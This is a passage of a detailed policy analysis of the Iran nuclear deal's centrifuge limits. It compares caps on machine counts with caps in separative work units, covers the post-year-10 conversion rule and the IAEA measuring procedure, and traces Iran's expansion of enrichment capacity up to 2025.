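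| III: until 2026–2031 | 9,400 SWU a year, installed | newer models, with older ones retired to match | single cascades only |

Crisis Group estimated a breakout time of nine to ten months with the first-phase cap and less than 200 kg of enriched uranium hexafluoride, and a little over six months at 9,400 SWU. In the third phase, Iran could also manufacture advanced machines with a combined capacity of up to 9,000 SWU a year if it left them uninstalled and stored the rotors separately. The Arms Control Association's *Iran’s Inflexibility on Enrichment a Barrier to Progress on Nuclear Deal* describes a slightly different schedule, in which Iran would halve its capacity for three to five years.

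The proposal also used SWU to limit research, whereas the deal later listed models by name. Based on 2016 estimates, a ceiling of 10 SWU per machine would have allowed the IR-6 in the second phase but excluded the IR-8. Unlike a list, the ceiling would also have covered models Iran had not yet invented. But someone would have had to measure each prototype's capacity before deciding whether Iran could test it.

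The proposed cap in SWU depended heavily on agreed outputs for each model, and in 2014 those outputs were guesses for every model except the IR-1. Crisis Group credited the IR-1 with 0.9 SWU a year and the IR-2m with three to five times as much, so a cap of 9,400 SWU could have allowed anywhere from 2,100 to 3,500 IR-2ms. If the parties had settled on 3,500 and the machines had then performed at the top of the range, Iran would have had almost 16,000 SWU a year and a breakout time of less than four months.

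Iran and the six powers disagreed even about the IR-1's output. In June 2015, Heinonen and Henderson still urged the parties to write a limit of 5,000 SWU a year into the final text. That limit would have allowed about 3,850 machines at their estimate of 1.3 SWU per IR-1, but roughly twice as many at Iran's figure of 0.66. The parties would have had to agree on the IR-1's output before signing, whereas a count of IR-1s let each government keep its own estimate.

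The Washington Institute paper's figures for the test cascades were a better argument for capping total capacity. The IR-1, IR-2m and IR-4 cascades at the Natanz pilot plant could together do 1,300 to 1,700 SWU a year, about a third of the capacity that the framework allowed in the production hall. A cap on Iran's total capacity would have included this work, which a limit on IR-1s at the main plant would have missed. The final deal closed this gap by requiring Iran to take down the large test cascades. A cap on one model needs extra clauses like this wherever other machines might operate.

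### Slowing or disconnecting the machines

Iran had political reasons to keep its centrifuges in place, and two of the ideas raised in 2014 would have let it do so.

Iran proposed to run its centrifuges more slowly and feed them less uranium. According to Albright, this could have cut the output of its plants by as much as a third without removing any centrifuges. Iran was then operating 9,400 SWU a year, enough to make material for a bomb from natural uranium in 6.4 months. Cutting output by a third would have lengthened that to about 9.6 months, but operators could have restored the old speed and feed rate within a day. Western negotiators rejected the offer, understandably, since breakout time has to describe what Iran could do after it stopped complying.

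Edelman and Ross (2014), two former American officials who led a JINSA task force, made this a general objection to SWU in *Separative Work Units (SWU) and a Final Deal with Iran*. They agreed that SWU measures current output and breakout time more accurately than a machine count does. But they thought it was a less reliable limit on what Iran could potentially do, because Iran could comply with all its equipment intact and remain "a flip of the switch away" from rushing to build a bomb.

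The objection is sound for a limit on the work a plant does in a year. It is much weaker against a limit on installed capacity, which would count each machine's full rated output however slowly the machine was running. Crisis Group's third phase used installed capacity, but Iran's own offer that summer was to freeze its operating capacity at 9,400 SWU for perhaps three to seven years. A former Iranian official explained that Iran meant to keep installing centrifuges during the freeze without switching them on. The word "installed" would therefore have mattered at least as much in a capacity cap as it does in the deal's count of machines.

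In September 2014 the talks turned to a plan to leave centrifuges in place but disconnect them. Diplomats told the Associated Press, in a report that Fox News carried, that Iran would remove the piping between the machines and that Tehran was "cautiously receptive". Unconnected centrifuges have almost no useful capacity. JINSA's *Centrifuge Cascades and a Final Deal with Iran* (2014) observed that the argument over machine numbers was really about cascades. For a breakout time of six months to a year, Iran would have had to disconnect all but 12 to 24 of the 60 cascades it was running.

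The time gained by removing the pipes would depend on how fast Iran could put them back. Experts JINSA consulted gave estimates from several days to several months, and there was no precedent to narrow the range. Under the interim agreement, Iran had needed only a day or two to remove the pipes between two pairs of cascades at Fordow, but that was a much smaller job, and reconnection also requires tests. Albright's institute could not design a way to disable the plants in place that would hold for more than six months. Albright also recalled that North Korea had undone similar measures at its Yongbyon reactor complex faster than some American officials expected.

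JINSA also worried about detection. Cameras at Iran's plants monitored the gas entering and leaving a cascade but not the pipes inside it, and under ordinary rules inspectors could visit a cascade hall unannounced only four to 12 times a year. Daily access under the final deal would largely have removed that problem, but the short rebuilding time would have remained. Unless the agreement also limited models, Iran could also have replaced disconnected IR-1s with better machines and waited.

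According to Albright, American negotiators at one stage preferred to disable the surplus centrifuges in place. By April 2015 they had instead secured the machines' removal to monitored storage. At Fordow, however, 1,044 IR-1s stayed in place without uranium, an arrangement similar to the earlier idea.

### Which limit could both governments defend?

The table compares the four options on three practical tests, assuming that the capacity cap applies to installed machines and that the last two options have no separate limit on models.

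| Option | Can inspectors verify it? | Does it hold when machines improve? | Could each government defend it at home? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,060 IR-1s | yes, by counting | yes for new models, less surely for a better-run IR-1 | yes, with difficulty on both sides |
| 5,060 SWU a year of any model | only with an agreed output for each model | yes, if someone keeps the outputs up to date | more easily in Tehran than in Washington |
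| Slower machines and less gas | only by constant measurement | no | attractive in Tehran, unacceptable in Washington |
| Machines in place but disconnected | yes, with frequent visits | no | attractive in Tehran, awkward in Washington |

Crisis Group considered the third test decisive. It described the number of centrifuges as a proxy for older grievances, Iran's about foreign interference and the West's about Iran's conduct. It thought neither side's technical arguments were strong, because Iran had no current use for the output of the machines it was determined to keep, and the six powers were exaggerating the danger from a few thousand obsolete IR-1s under close inspection.

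Robert Einhorn, a former American nuclear negotiator, wrote in a March 2014 study for Brookings that gutting the programme, a source of national pride, had almost no support in Iran. President Rouhani had said at Davos that Iran would accept no limits on nuclear research and development. A senior Iranian official told Crisis Group that the 1,500 SWU on offer was "no different than zero enrichment". In the United States, 83 senators had signed a letter demanding that any agreement dismantle what they called Iran's nuclear weapons program. Leaving every centrifuge on its stand, slowed or disconnected, would have been very hard to present as dismantlement. JINSA argued that leaving the machines in place would also damage American credibility, because officials had already said that Iran must take much of its equipment apart.

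Each government could present a count of IR-1s favorably. American officials could say that installed machines had been cut by two-thirds and that only the oldest model would enrich uranium. Iranian officials could say that thousands of centrifuges were still spinning, that the surplus was in storage rather than scrapped, and that research on better models continued.

A capacity cap would have suited Iran's wish to modernise, but American officials would have had to explain to Congress why Iran was installing machines several times as powerful as the old ones. Crisis Group, which favoured modernisation, conceded that it was "politically difficult" for the six powers to justify letting Iran master more powerful centrifuges before it had done more to build trust. Crisis Group had also lowered its proposed opening cap, from 6,400 SWU in May to 4,500–5,400 in August, because Western governments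 had less room to compromise than before.

Stating the cap in SWU would also have had a drawback in Tehran. After Khamenei's speech, hardliners treated his long-term figure of 190,000 SWU as a red line. *Iran's Highly Enriched Bargaining Chip* (2014), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, calculated that reaching this figure would mean a ten- to twentyfold increase in Iran's capacity. Any newspaper reader could have seen that a cap of 5,060 SWU was less than 3 percent of Khamenei's figure. The comparison was less direct with a cap of 5,060 centrifuges, although Khamenei himself had given the conversion between centrifuges and SWU.

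The final terms were close to the first phase of the Crisis Group proposal. At 0.9 SWU a year each, 5,060 IR-1s do about 4,550 SWU a year, just inside the range for that phase. The surplus centrifuges went to Hall B, the storage site Crisis Group had suggested. The deal differed mainly in keeping IR-2ms out of the production hall for ten years, whereas Crisis Group would have let them in after two or three. In return, Iran could go on testing the IR-6 and IR-8 with uranium from the start, and both were more powerful than anything Crisis Group would have allowed in its first phase.

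## The conversion rule for newer models after year 10

For the three years after the ten-year cap on IR-1s, Iran was to install IR-2m and IR-4 machines in the production hall at Natanz. The number allowed would depend on how much separative work the machines did in a supervised test, with fewer allowed if they performed well. This moved the deal some way from a model-specific cap towards a capacity cap, but the rule held total capacity constant only within a limited range of measured outputs.

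### Iran's enrichment plan

The public text gives almost no figures for the years after year 10. Paragraph 52 of Annex I, as published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), commits Iran to "abide by its voluntary commitments" under a long-term enrichment plan. The IAEA was to confirm each year that the nature, scope and scale of Iran's work matched the plan. The plan contained the numbers of advanced machines. Iran had given it to the agency by Implementation Day (IAEA, 2016), but the parties did not publish it.

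The document leaked six months later. The first public account was an Associated Press report of 18 July 2016, carried by CBS News. It was based on a copy from a diplomat, which a second diplomat confirmed as genuine. Two weeks later the Institute for Science and International Security, which had also seen a copy, published the provisions section by section. The table combines these provisions with the limits in Annex I.

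| Years | IR-1 | IR-2m and IR-4 | IR-6 and IR-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–10 | up to 5,060 enriching | small-scale testing only | tests of up to 30 machines of each; manufacture of up to 200 of each a year, without rotors |
| 11–13 | gradually retired | 2,500–3,500 in production by the end of year 13 | one full cascade of each (up to 150 IR-6s and 84 IR-8s) from the middle of year 12 |
| 14–15 | no limit on numbers | no limit on numbers | manufacture of up to 200 of each a year |

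Iran would begin year 11 by taking IR-2ms, IR-4s or both out of storage. The IR-2m was the safer choice. According to the Institute, the IR-4 had not worked well, partly because its carbon-fibre bellows crack more easily than the IR-2m's steel ones. Iran had stored the 1,008 IR-2ms from the main plant and up to 164 machines of each model from the pilot plant. At their 2016 outputs, these could do almost 5,000 SWU a year, nearly as much as all 5,060 IR-1s. Iran would have had to build the remaining 2,000 or so centrifuges.

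### From measured output to a number of machines

A footnote to the plan contains the conversion rule. If s is the output attributed to a model, in SWU a year for each machine, the number of machines allowed by the end of year 13 is

- 3,500 if s is 3.6 or less
- 2,500 if s is 5 or more
- inversely proportional to s in between, or about 12,600 / s

The two end points give slightly different total capacities, 12,600 SWU (3,500 × 3.6) and 12,500 SWU (2,500 × 5). Using 12,600 for all models below 5 SWU gives 2,520 machines just below that point, compared with 2,500 at 5 SWU, a difference too small to matter. The breakout times in the next table assume, as before, that Iran starts from natural uranium, needs 5,000 SWU and reinstalls nothing.

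| Output attributed to each machine (SWU a year) | Machines allowed | Total capacity (SWU a year) | Simple breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 3,500 | 10,500 | 5.7 months |
| 3.7 | 3,405 | 12,600 | 4.8 months |
| 4.2 | 3,000 | 12,600 | 4.8 months |
| 5.0 | 2,500 | 12,500 | 4.8 months |
| 6.0 | 2,500 | 15,000 | 4.0 months |

For centrifuges rated between 3.6 and 5 SWU a year, the rule caps total capacity at roughly 12,500 SWU a year. If the machines improve within this range, Iran may have fewer of them, and the total stays the same. The IR-2m and IR-4 were expected to fall in this range, since the IR-2m had averaged 3.7 SWU in full cascades and the IR-4 had averaged 3.8.

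Outside that range, the rule limits only the number of machines. If the model performed below 3.6 SWU, Iran could not make up the shortfall with extra centrifuges. At 3.3 SWU, the lower estimate analysts gave for the IR-4 in 2021, Iran would have had 11,550 SWU a year. If the model exceeded 5 SWU, Iran could still keep all 2,500 machines, so each additional SWU per machine would add 2,500 SWU a year to the total, about half the capacity of the original 5,060 IR-1s.

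Under the plan, if Iran installed both models, it would divide the allowance between them proportionally. For example, with IR-2ms at 3.7 SWU and IR-4s at 4.2, it could use half of each model's allowance, about 1,700 IR-2ms and 1,500 IR-4s, for the same total of 12,600 SWU a year. Any IR-1s still running would reduce the allowance on the same basis, so keeping 1,000 of them would reduce the IR-2m allowance by 270.

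The IR-6 and IR-8 stayed outside the conversion rule. Iran could have one full cascade of each, whatever the machines' output. The Institute projected 6.5 SWU a year for each IR-6 and 13 for each IR-8, which would give the IR-6 cascade a capacity of 975 SWU a year and the IR-8 cascade 1,092. The two totals are close enough to suggest that the negotiators sized the cascades by capacity, even though they wrote the limits as numbers of machines.

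### The gap above 5 SWU

The Institute saw the fixed number above 5 SWU as an incentive for Iran to speed up the rotors of its IR-2ms and IR-4s. The Institute considered this difficult but achievable and found nothing in the plan or the public text that prohibited it. Iran could test the IR-4 with uranium throughout the first ten years, and much of what it learned would also apply to the IR-2m. Iran would probably have needed better materials and equipment from abroad, some of which required approval through the deal's procurement channel.

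Under Section 4.7 of the plan, if measured performance changes, the number of machines will go up or down every eight months "on a SWU equivalent basis". The other parties could have argued that this also applies above 5 SWU, so that Iran could have only about 2,080 machines if each did 6 SWU. Iran could have replied that the footnote gives 2,500 for "5 or greater" and that the main clause sets a range of 2,500 to 3,500. Iran's reading seems more natural, because the 2,500 figure would otherwise have no purpose.

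The other counterargument comes from the template that defines each centrifuge model. The IAEA's *Communication datée du 21 décembre 2016 envoyée à l’Agence* (2017), the French version of a circular containing eight Joint Commission documents, reproduces the blank template. For each model, Iran had to enter the rotor's length and inner diameter, the casing's dimensions, the number of bellows, and the materials of the rotor tubes and bellows. It also had to estimate the model's separative capacity once engineers had it working well. Iran needed the Joint Commission's approval to depart from any of these entries.

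The form does not include rotor speed, so if Iran made the same machine spin faster, only the capacity estimate would show the change. Some dimensions have stated tolerances, such as 5 percent for rotor length in every model except the IR-1, but the capacity estimate has none. The other parties could have treated a much higher output as an unapproved change of model, although holding Iran strictly to an estimate would be odd. A change to stronger rotor material would have been easier to challenge, because the form requires the material's specifications or trade name and the IAEA had to check the material before Iran used it.

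An IR-2m would have needed 35 percent more output to get from 3.7 to 5 SWU, so Iran would have had to improve its machines considerably before it could benefit from the flaw.

### Measuring a cascade

The Joint Commission settled how to measure output two days before Implementation Day. EEAS's *Procedure to determine the SWU attribution* (2016) gives the steps:

1. Iran declares the rotor speed, gas flows, temperature and cascade configuration it will use. The configuration has to be the one it uses for production.
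2. The IAEA picks a cascade at random and checks that every centrifuge in it is running and that the valves are set as declared.
3. Iran feeds the cascade with natural uranium hexafluoride at a constant rate for nine hours, which gives the flows time to settle.
4. For the next three hours, Iran collects all the product and all the tails in containers that inspectors have verified to be empty.
5. Iran and the IAEA weigh the material. Iran mixes it until it is uniform, and each side analyses half of the samples, the IAEA in its own laboratory.
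6. Iran repeats the run with the feed 15 percent above and 15 percent below the declared rate. It then carries out the whole set of three runs again on the same cascade.

The six runs would take three days if they followed one another directly. The result is the average of only the two runs at the declared rate. The IAEA could order a repeat if the data looked abnormal.

The formula, which the IAEA circular prints, is the ordinary value balance scaled up from the test to a year and divided among the machines:

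SWU per machine = (31,557,600 / (t·n)) × [P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f)]

Here t is the length of the collection in seconds, n is the number of centrifuges, and 31,557,600 is the number of seconds in a year. The other symbols have the same meanings as in the value balance.

A cascade of 164 IR-2ms that produces uranium at 3.5 percent and leaves tails at 0.4 percent might yield 57 grams of uranium as product and 510 grams as tails in three hours. The value balance is then 0.208 SWU. With t at 10,800 seconds and n at 164, the multiplier is 17.8, which gives 3.7 SWU a year for each machine. The result is sensitive to the tails, as it was in the estimates for the IR-1. If the laboratory recorded 0.41 percent instead of 0.40 and nothing else changed, the result would fall by about 6 percent, so thorough mixing of the samples matters.

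This procedure would have resolved most of what analysts argued about in 2009 and 2010, because inspectors would account for all the gas and know that every machine was running. The result would also be in kilograms of uranium and include losses within a cascade.

The procedure exempts the IR-1 from this test and assigns it 1.0 SWU a year "based on historic experience". That avoided another argument about the machine and gave the expansion an agreed starting point of 5,060 SWU a year. It also gave Iran a reason to retire its IR-1s promptly. If each one actually produced only 0.8 SWU a year, 1,000 of them would use up 1,000 SWU of the allowance but supply only 800.

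A fixed figure also means that no official measurement would have detected an improvement in the IR-1 during the first ten years. The procedure therefore does not support the Belfer Center's reading of paragraph 55, that a significantly better IR-1 would have put Iran over its cap.

Iran was to measure the new models on a schedule. In the six months before year 10, it would test a small cascade of IR-4s, without sharing the results, to learn roughly what to expect. The first official test would take place at the start of year 11, once Iran had installed a cascade of either model, and the result would determine how many more cascades it could install. Iran would repeat the test every eight months, for a total of five tests by the end of year 13. If the IR-2m improved from 3.7 to 4.2 SWU, for example, the final allowance would fall by about 400 machines. Early on, Iran could adjust by installing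 fewer machines, but late in year 13 it might have to remove some.

### The incentive to test badly

Within the middle range, a lower test result would give Iran more centrifuges, and Iran chose the test settings. If a machine could produce 5 SWU a year but Iran declared a lower rotor speed, at which it produced 3.6, Iran would get 3,500 machines instead of 2,500. At full speed they would supply 17,500 SWU a year, 40 percent more than intended, and the simple breakout time would fall from 4.8 months to 3.4.

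Iran would have had little incentive to seek a lower result for the IR-2m as it stood in 2016. A result of 3.6 instead of 3.7 would have gained it 95 machines, and a result below 3.6 would have gained it no more. The incentive would have grown as the machines improved.

The random choice of cascade would stop Iran from submitting its worst one for testing, but would not help if Iran ran them all at a modest speed. The extra runs at different feed rates are a better safeguard. If a cascade did noticeably more work with 15 percent more gas, inspectors would know that the declared feed rate was below the best rate. But they could not use the higher figure in the result, and the procedure includes no runs at other rotor speeds. It requires Iran to use its production configuration during the test, but does not require it to keep to the declared speed afterwards.

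Inspectors would still have been measuring the plant's production, and would have noticed if Iran had made much more enriched uranium over the following months than the tested output allowed. So Iran would have had to keep the extra capacity in reserve, to use only in a breakout. It would have given up little by doing so, because the 300 kg stock limit was still in force and a plant of 12,600 SWU a year could make that much in five or six weeks. The conversion rule is therefore open to the objection that the JINSA task force raised against SWU limits in 2014, though to a lesser degree, since the number of machines could never exceed 3,500.

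If the two laboratories disagreed, the IAEA would raise the matter with Iran and then refer it to the Joint Commission. The procedure does not specify how the Commission would break a deadlock, whereas Annex I allows five of the Commission's eight members to decide disputes about access to suspicious sites.

### Breakout time by year 13

Under the plan, capacity grows at a "roughly linear rate" from 5,060 SWU a year to 12,600, an increase of about 2,500 SWU each year.

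| End of | Capacity from IR-1s, IR-2ms and IR-4s (SWU a year) | Simple breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| Year 10 | 5,060 | 11.9 months |
| Year 11 | 7,600 | 7.9 months |
| Year 12 | 10,100 | 5.9 months |
| Year 13 | 12,600 | 4.8 months |

The Associated Press reasoned that Iran would be enriching at more than twice the earlier rate, so the breakout time would drop to six months or less. In August 2015, after talking to American and European officials, the Institute had estimated six months. After seeing the plan, it lowered its estimate to four. It added the capacity of the IR-6 and IR-8 cascades to the 12,500 SWU a year from the other models, for a total of 14,567 SWU a year. That is about three times Iran's capacity in 2016, so it divided the official twelve months by three. The Institute conceded that this scaling may underestimate the breakout time.

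The 12,500 may already include the IR-6 and IR-8 cascades. The clause on linear growth refers to installed capacity "including the capacity of full-scale lead cascades", and the plan elsewhere calls the IR-6 and IR-8 cascades lead cascades. If the total includes them, the Institute's method gives just under five months. But the conversion formula deducts nothing for them, so it is reasonable for the Institute to add them to the total. On either reading, four to five months is a better estimate for the end of year 13 than six.

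The American government disputed the AP's account on the day it appeared. In a written statement carried by CBS News, Mark Toner, the State Department's deputy spokesman, denied that there was any secret document or deal. He said officials had always acknowledged that breakout time would shorten after year 10, but that it "does not go off a cliff" and the department did not expect it to halve to six months by year 11. At a briefing the next day, the State Department (2016) said the first decade would be followed by "measured, incremental growth" consistent with a peaceful programme.

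Toner was right about year 11. Under the plan's linear schedule, the simple breakout time would still be almost eight months at the end of that year. It would reach six months only near the end of year 12, or somewhat earlier if the IR-6 and IR-8 cascades were already running. But the reply did not address year 13, which the plan was leading up to.

Toner also said that the limit on enriched uranium, which lasted until year 15, would keep the decline gradual. The limit mattered a great deal, because a plant of 14,567 SWU a year could make enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb in about one month with ample uranium at 3.5 percent, but would need about four months starting from natural uranium. However, the limit could not prevent the fall from twelve months to four, because the centrifuges caused it. A larger plant would also reach the limit faster. If 5,000 IR-1s made 100 kg of low-enriched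 hexafluoride a month, as Albright expected, the plant of year 13 would make nearly 300 kg, so Iran would have to export or dilute its whole permitted stock every month.

Spare machines could have shortened the time further. Under the plan, Iran would make only as many centrifuges as were "consistent with" the programme it described, but neither the plan nor the deal defines that phrase. The Institute feared that Iran would use the phrase to justify making hundreds or thousands of extra IR-2ms and IR-4s, given Iran's aim of 100,000 SWU a year soon after year 13.

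The allowance for the more powerful models raises a similar problem. Annex I let Iran make up to 200 complete IR-6s and 200 IR-8s a year after year 10, or 600 of each by the end of year 13, but the full cascades needed only 150 and 84. On the Institute's projections, the surplus could have done about 9,600 SWU a year, three-quarters of what the conversion rule allowed. The other parties could have objected to the surplus, since the clause ties production to Iran's "needs". The machines would also have stayed in monitored storage at Natanz until final assembly, so Iran could not have used them without inspectors noticing. Still, the conversion rule limited installed capacity, and a government planning a breakout would also consider the stored machines.

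### A voluntary plan that the public could not read

The commitments in the plan are voluntary, according to both paragraph 52 and Iran. The Institute warned that Iran might change the plan on its own and install advanced machines faster, and did not see what the other parties could do about it. The diplomat who gave the Associated Press its copy of the plan considered the document formally separate from the deal but in effect an integral part of it.

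The wording of paragraph 52 supports the diplomat's view, because it provides that Iran "will abide by" the commitments and has the IAEA check them every year. Breaking the plan would therefore have meant breaking the deal, though the case for a breach would have been weaker if Iran had submitted a revised plan first. Enforcement would also have been harder by then, because Resolution 2231, which contained the snapback procedure, was due to end in October 2025, before the conversion rule came into use. The threat of restored UN sanctions, which backed the ten-year cap on IR-1s for almost its whole life, would therefore not have backed the conversion rule.

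American officials said the plan was secret because Iran had submitted it as part of a safeguards declaration, which the IAEA treats as confidential. The Institute rejected this explanation. It found nothing in the plan more sensitive than the rest of the deal, much of which Annex I already made public. A footnote to paragraph 52 also let the IAEA share the plan with every member of the Joint Commission, and members of Congress had been able to read it. *Iran Requests IAEA Review Security* (Davenport, 2016) reports that after the leak, Iran asked the IAEA to review how it gave experts access to secret information, and that the agency denied being the source.

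Governments could still enforce the rule despite the secrecy, since all the parties had the text. But for a year after the deal, nobody outside government could calculate how fast capacity would grow after year 10, which affected public debate. The Joint Commission's measuring procedure became public later in 2016, when the IAEA circulated *Communication dated 21 December 2016 to the Agency* (2016). Anyone could then read how inspectors would measure an IR-2m, but the figures for converting the result into a number of machines were available only through the leak.

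### Why nobody applied the rule

The Associated Press, Davenport and the Institute all dated year 11 to 2027. The Associated Press specified January, "11 years after the deal was implemented". But the Institute also described 2016 as the first year, which would make 2026 the eleventh.

Year 11 almost certainly began in January 2026. The time limits in Annex I run from Implementation Day, so the ten-year cap ended on 16 January 2026, and under the plan Iran starts year 11 with the capacity of 5,060 IR-1s. The plan's testing schedule supports the same date. One stage of testing lasts until eight and a half years after Implementation Day, and the next begins a year and a half before the end of year 10, so the two stages meet only if year 10 ends exactly ten years after Implementation Day. If year 11 had begun in 2027, the main plant would have had no numerical limit for a year.

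By then there was no working agreement. Iran began to abandon its commitments in May 2019 and stopped implementing them altogether on 23 February 2021, according to the IAEA. When Israel attacked in June 2025, Iran had more than 20,000 centrifuges of four models in 125 full-sized cascades. Albright and colleagues estimated its installed capacity in February 2025 at about 58,800 SWU a year, more than four times what the rule would have allowed at the end of year 13. By the start of year 11, snapback had restored the earlier UN resolutions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program*.

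The first official test would have required inspectors to enter the plant at Natanz and pick a cascade. They had last visited the main plant on 27 May 2025. In June 2026 the IAEA reported that it had no access to any of Iran's four declared enrichment plants and could provide no information on the current number of centrifuges. Starting year 11 in January 2027 instead changes little, because inspectors had not returned to the bombed sites by mid-November 2026. The test on a small cascade of IR-4s was due in the second half of 2024, more than three years after Iran stopped observing the deal. Iran was never meant to share that result, so outsiders would not have learned it in any case.

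## How the count worked from 2016 to 2026

Iran kept to the limit of 5,060 IR-1s in 30 cascades at the main Natanz plant from Implementation Day until at least early 2019, nine months after the United States left the deal. The IAEA repeated this finding in nearly the same words in its quarterly reports, and recorded how many stored IR-1s Iran had used to replace broken ones.

### Replacements and stored machines

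Iran drew no replacement centrifuges from storage in the first months, according to the IAEA's May 2016 report. It had drawn 96 by the September 2016 report and another 48 by the November report. The numbers in later reports were smaller: 20 in February 2018, none in May, 34 in August and none in early 2019.

These seven reports record 198 replacements in total, or about 28 a quarter. At that rate Iran was replacing roughly 2 percent of its enriching IR-1s a year, and its 12,200 spares would have lasted about a century before the stock fell to 500, the level at which Iran could build new ones. With so few replacements, Iran also could not have gained much capacity by exchanging weak machines for better ones, which had been a worry about the replacement rules. If all 198 replacements had produced 1.0 SWU a year in place of machines producing 0.75, the plant would have gained about 50 SWU a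 year, or 1 percent.

In November 2016 the agency changed its wording slightly, from reporting that 5,060 machines "have remained installed" to reporting "no more than" 5,060. The new phrase probably allows for the time between removing a failed machine and installing its replacement.

Inspectors also tracked the surplus. At the end of May 2019, the IAEA reported that all the centrifuges and equipment in storage were still under continuous monitoring, according to AP's *Iran's centrifuge use questioned by UN atomic watchdog*. So for more than three years, the agency knew how many machines were enriching at Natanz and how many more Iran could bring back.

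### How many is "around ten"?

The arguments over compliance concerned the advanced centrifuges in the test area, where some limits were loosely worded. By January 2017 the parties had agreed on nine documents clarifying the deal, and the agency shared them with its member states (IAEA, 2020). One of them set out the procedure for measuring a cascade's output.

The number of IR-6s became a problem in May 2019. Iran International's *IAEA's New Report* says that the deal let Iran install "around 10" in its first eight years, and that the agency had found 33 at Natanz. That number also exceeds both the later allowance of 20 that Iran International gives and the 30 that Annex I permits Iran to test from mid-2024.

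Iran could have argued that the IR-6 clause limits how many machines it tests, while the IR-1 cap limits how many it installs, and that some of the 33 IR-6s were idle. That argument would have been weak with so many machines, but a cascade of 13 would have been a harder case, because an inspector could count the centrifuges but would have no way to decide whether 13 was "around 10".

The 23 extra IR-6s added little enrichment capacity. At 5 SWU a year each, they could do 115 SWU a year, about 2 percent of the work credited to the permitted IR-1s, and the deal required Iran to mix their product back with the tails. The extra machines mattered more for what Iran's engineers could learn from running a larger cascade.

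The manufacture of spare parts could be disputed in a similar way. Iran could make only the components that its permitted activities required, but Annex I does not say how many spare rotors a test programme needs. For the IR-1, anyone could judge the need from the replacements in the quarterly reports. Outsiders could not do this for the advanced models, because the agency did not publish the inventory of rotor tubes and bellows.

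### From one model to four

Iran broke the limits surrounding the cap on IR-1s before it broke the cap itself. Lincy and Milhollin (2025), in *Iran's Nuclear Timetable*, date the main steps:

- **July and August 2019:** Iran enriches above 3.67 percent and exceeds the 300 kg stock limit.
- **September 2019:** It tests more advanced centrifuges, and more types of them, than the deal allows.
- **November 2019:** It resumes enrichment at Fordow and at the Natanz pilot plant.
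- **5 January 2020:** It announces that it will no longer limit the number of its centrifuges.
- **October and November 2020:** It installs IR-2ms in the main plant and begins enriching with a cascade of 174.
- **January to April 2021:** It enriches to 20 percent at Fordow, begins installing IR-6s there, and then enriches to 60 percent.

FDD's *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report Analysis* (2019) described several of the breaches as "not fully reversible" in November 2019, a year before the first IR-2m cascade began production. Iran could export extra uranium or switch off extra machines, but its engineers would keep what they had learned.

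The first IR-2m cascade at the main plant shows why the deal specified a centrifuge model. The cascade added a little over 3 percent to the number of machines in the hall, but about 16 percent to the hall's capacity, if each IR-2m did 3.67 SWU a year and each IR-1 did 0.8.

For the next two years Iran expanded almost entirely in this way. By February 2022 it had 6,272 IR-1s installed, only 168 more than the 6,104 the deal allowed at Natanz and Fordow. But it was also enriching with 1,856 advanced centrifuges, which together could do more separative work than all the IR-1s.

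Iran also moved faster than Salehi had thought possible in 2014, when he said a new model needed about two years in a cascade of 164 before mass production. *Beyond the IR-1* (Voûte and Lincy, 2021) reports that Iran began testing a cascade of 72 IR-6s in early 2020 and had 135 running by June. It started installing the model at Fordow in February 2021. By August 2021, the pilot plant's IR-6 cascade had 164 machines and was enriching uranium to up to 60 percent.

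Voûte and Lincy conclude that Iran had become confident in its advanced centrifuges, although they allow that it may also have wanted leverage in negotiations. These motives are hard to separate in 2021, but the later expansion is strong evidence that the machines worked. Iran had about 7,000 IR-2ms installed by May 2025, up from just over 1,000 in August 2021.

### Machines and capacity in May 2025

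Inspectors last counted Iran's centrifuges on 27 and 28 May 2025, about two weeks before the strikes began. The table multiplies Iran Watch's figure for the number of centrifuges of each model that were accumulating enriched uranium by the most recent estimate of that model's output in a full cascade.

| Model | Machines enriching | Share of machines | Assumed output (SWU a year each) | Capacity (SWU a year) | Share of capacity |
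|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR-1 | 7,260 | 40% | 0.8 | 5,800 | 12% |
| IR-2m | 5,666 | 32% | 3.67 | 20,800 | 44% |
| IR-4 | 2,489 | 14% | 3.3 | 8,200 | 17% |
| IR-6 | 2,552 | 14% | 5.0 | 12,800 | 27% |
| Total | 17,967 | 100% | 2.65 on average | 47,600 | 100% |

The IR-1 was still the most common model, but it supplied only an eighth of the capacity. The number of centrifuges enriching uranium had grown to 3.6 times the 5,060 of 2016, and their capacity to nearly 12 times its 2016 level, assuming 0.8 SWU a year per IR-1 at both dates.

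All four outputs are assumptions when applied to the whole fleet, and only those for the IR-1 and IR-6 are based on production data. Iran Watch also estimated the number of IR-2m and IR-4 machines at the main plant by multiplying the number of cascades by the usual number of machines in each, either 174 or 166. The table omits 48 smaller test machines, which hardly affect the total.

Lincy and Milhollin use higher annual outputs of 4 SWU for the IR-2m and IR-4 and 6.6 SWU for the IR-6, which would raise the total to about 55,300 SWU a year. Their IR-6 figure is the minimum output per machine that two cascades at Fordow must have achieved in 2022 to supply the IR-1s there with 5 percent feed. The lower IR-6 figure comes from cascades making 60 percent uranium, where losses may be greater, so both figures could be right for the enrichment they describe. They put the total capacity of the IR-6s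 4,100 SWU a year apart, which is roughly the capacity of the entire plant the deal permitted, at 0.8 SWU a machine. The IR-1 supplies between 10 and 12 percent of the total on either set of figures, so the comparison between machine numbers and capacity holds with both.

A cap on total capacity would have reflected the change much better than a cap on the number of machines regardless of type. But neither would have shown how close Iran was to a bomb by then, because Iran also held more than 400 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent. Lincy and Milhollin calculate that one weapon needs about 34 kg of this material and only 96 SWU of further enrichment. The machines operating at Natanz and Fordow could have done that in less than a day. Even 5,060 IR-1s at 0.8 SWU a year each would have taken only about nine days in theory, so returning to the old number of machines would have achieved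 very little unless Iran also gave up the uranium.

### Why a restored cap promised less than a year

In 2021 and early 2022, Iran and the other parties negotiated over a return to the original terms, including the cap of 5,060 IR-1s and the 300 kg stock limit. By February 2022, the Biden administration reportedly expected a restored deal to leave Iran with a breakout time well below a year.

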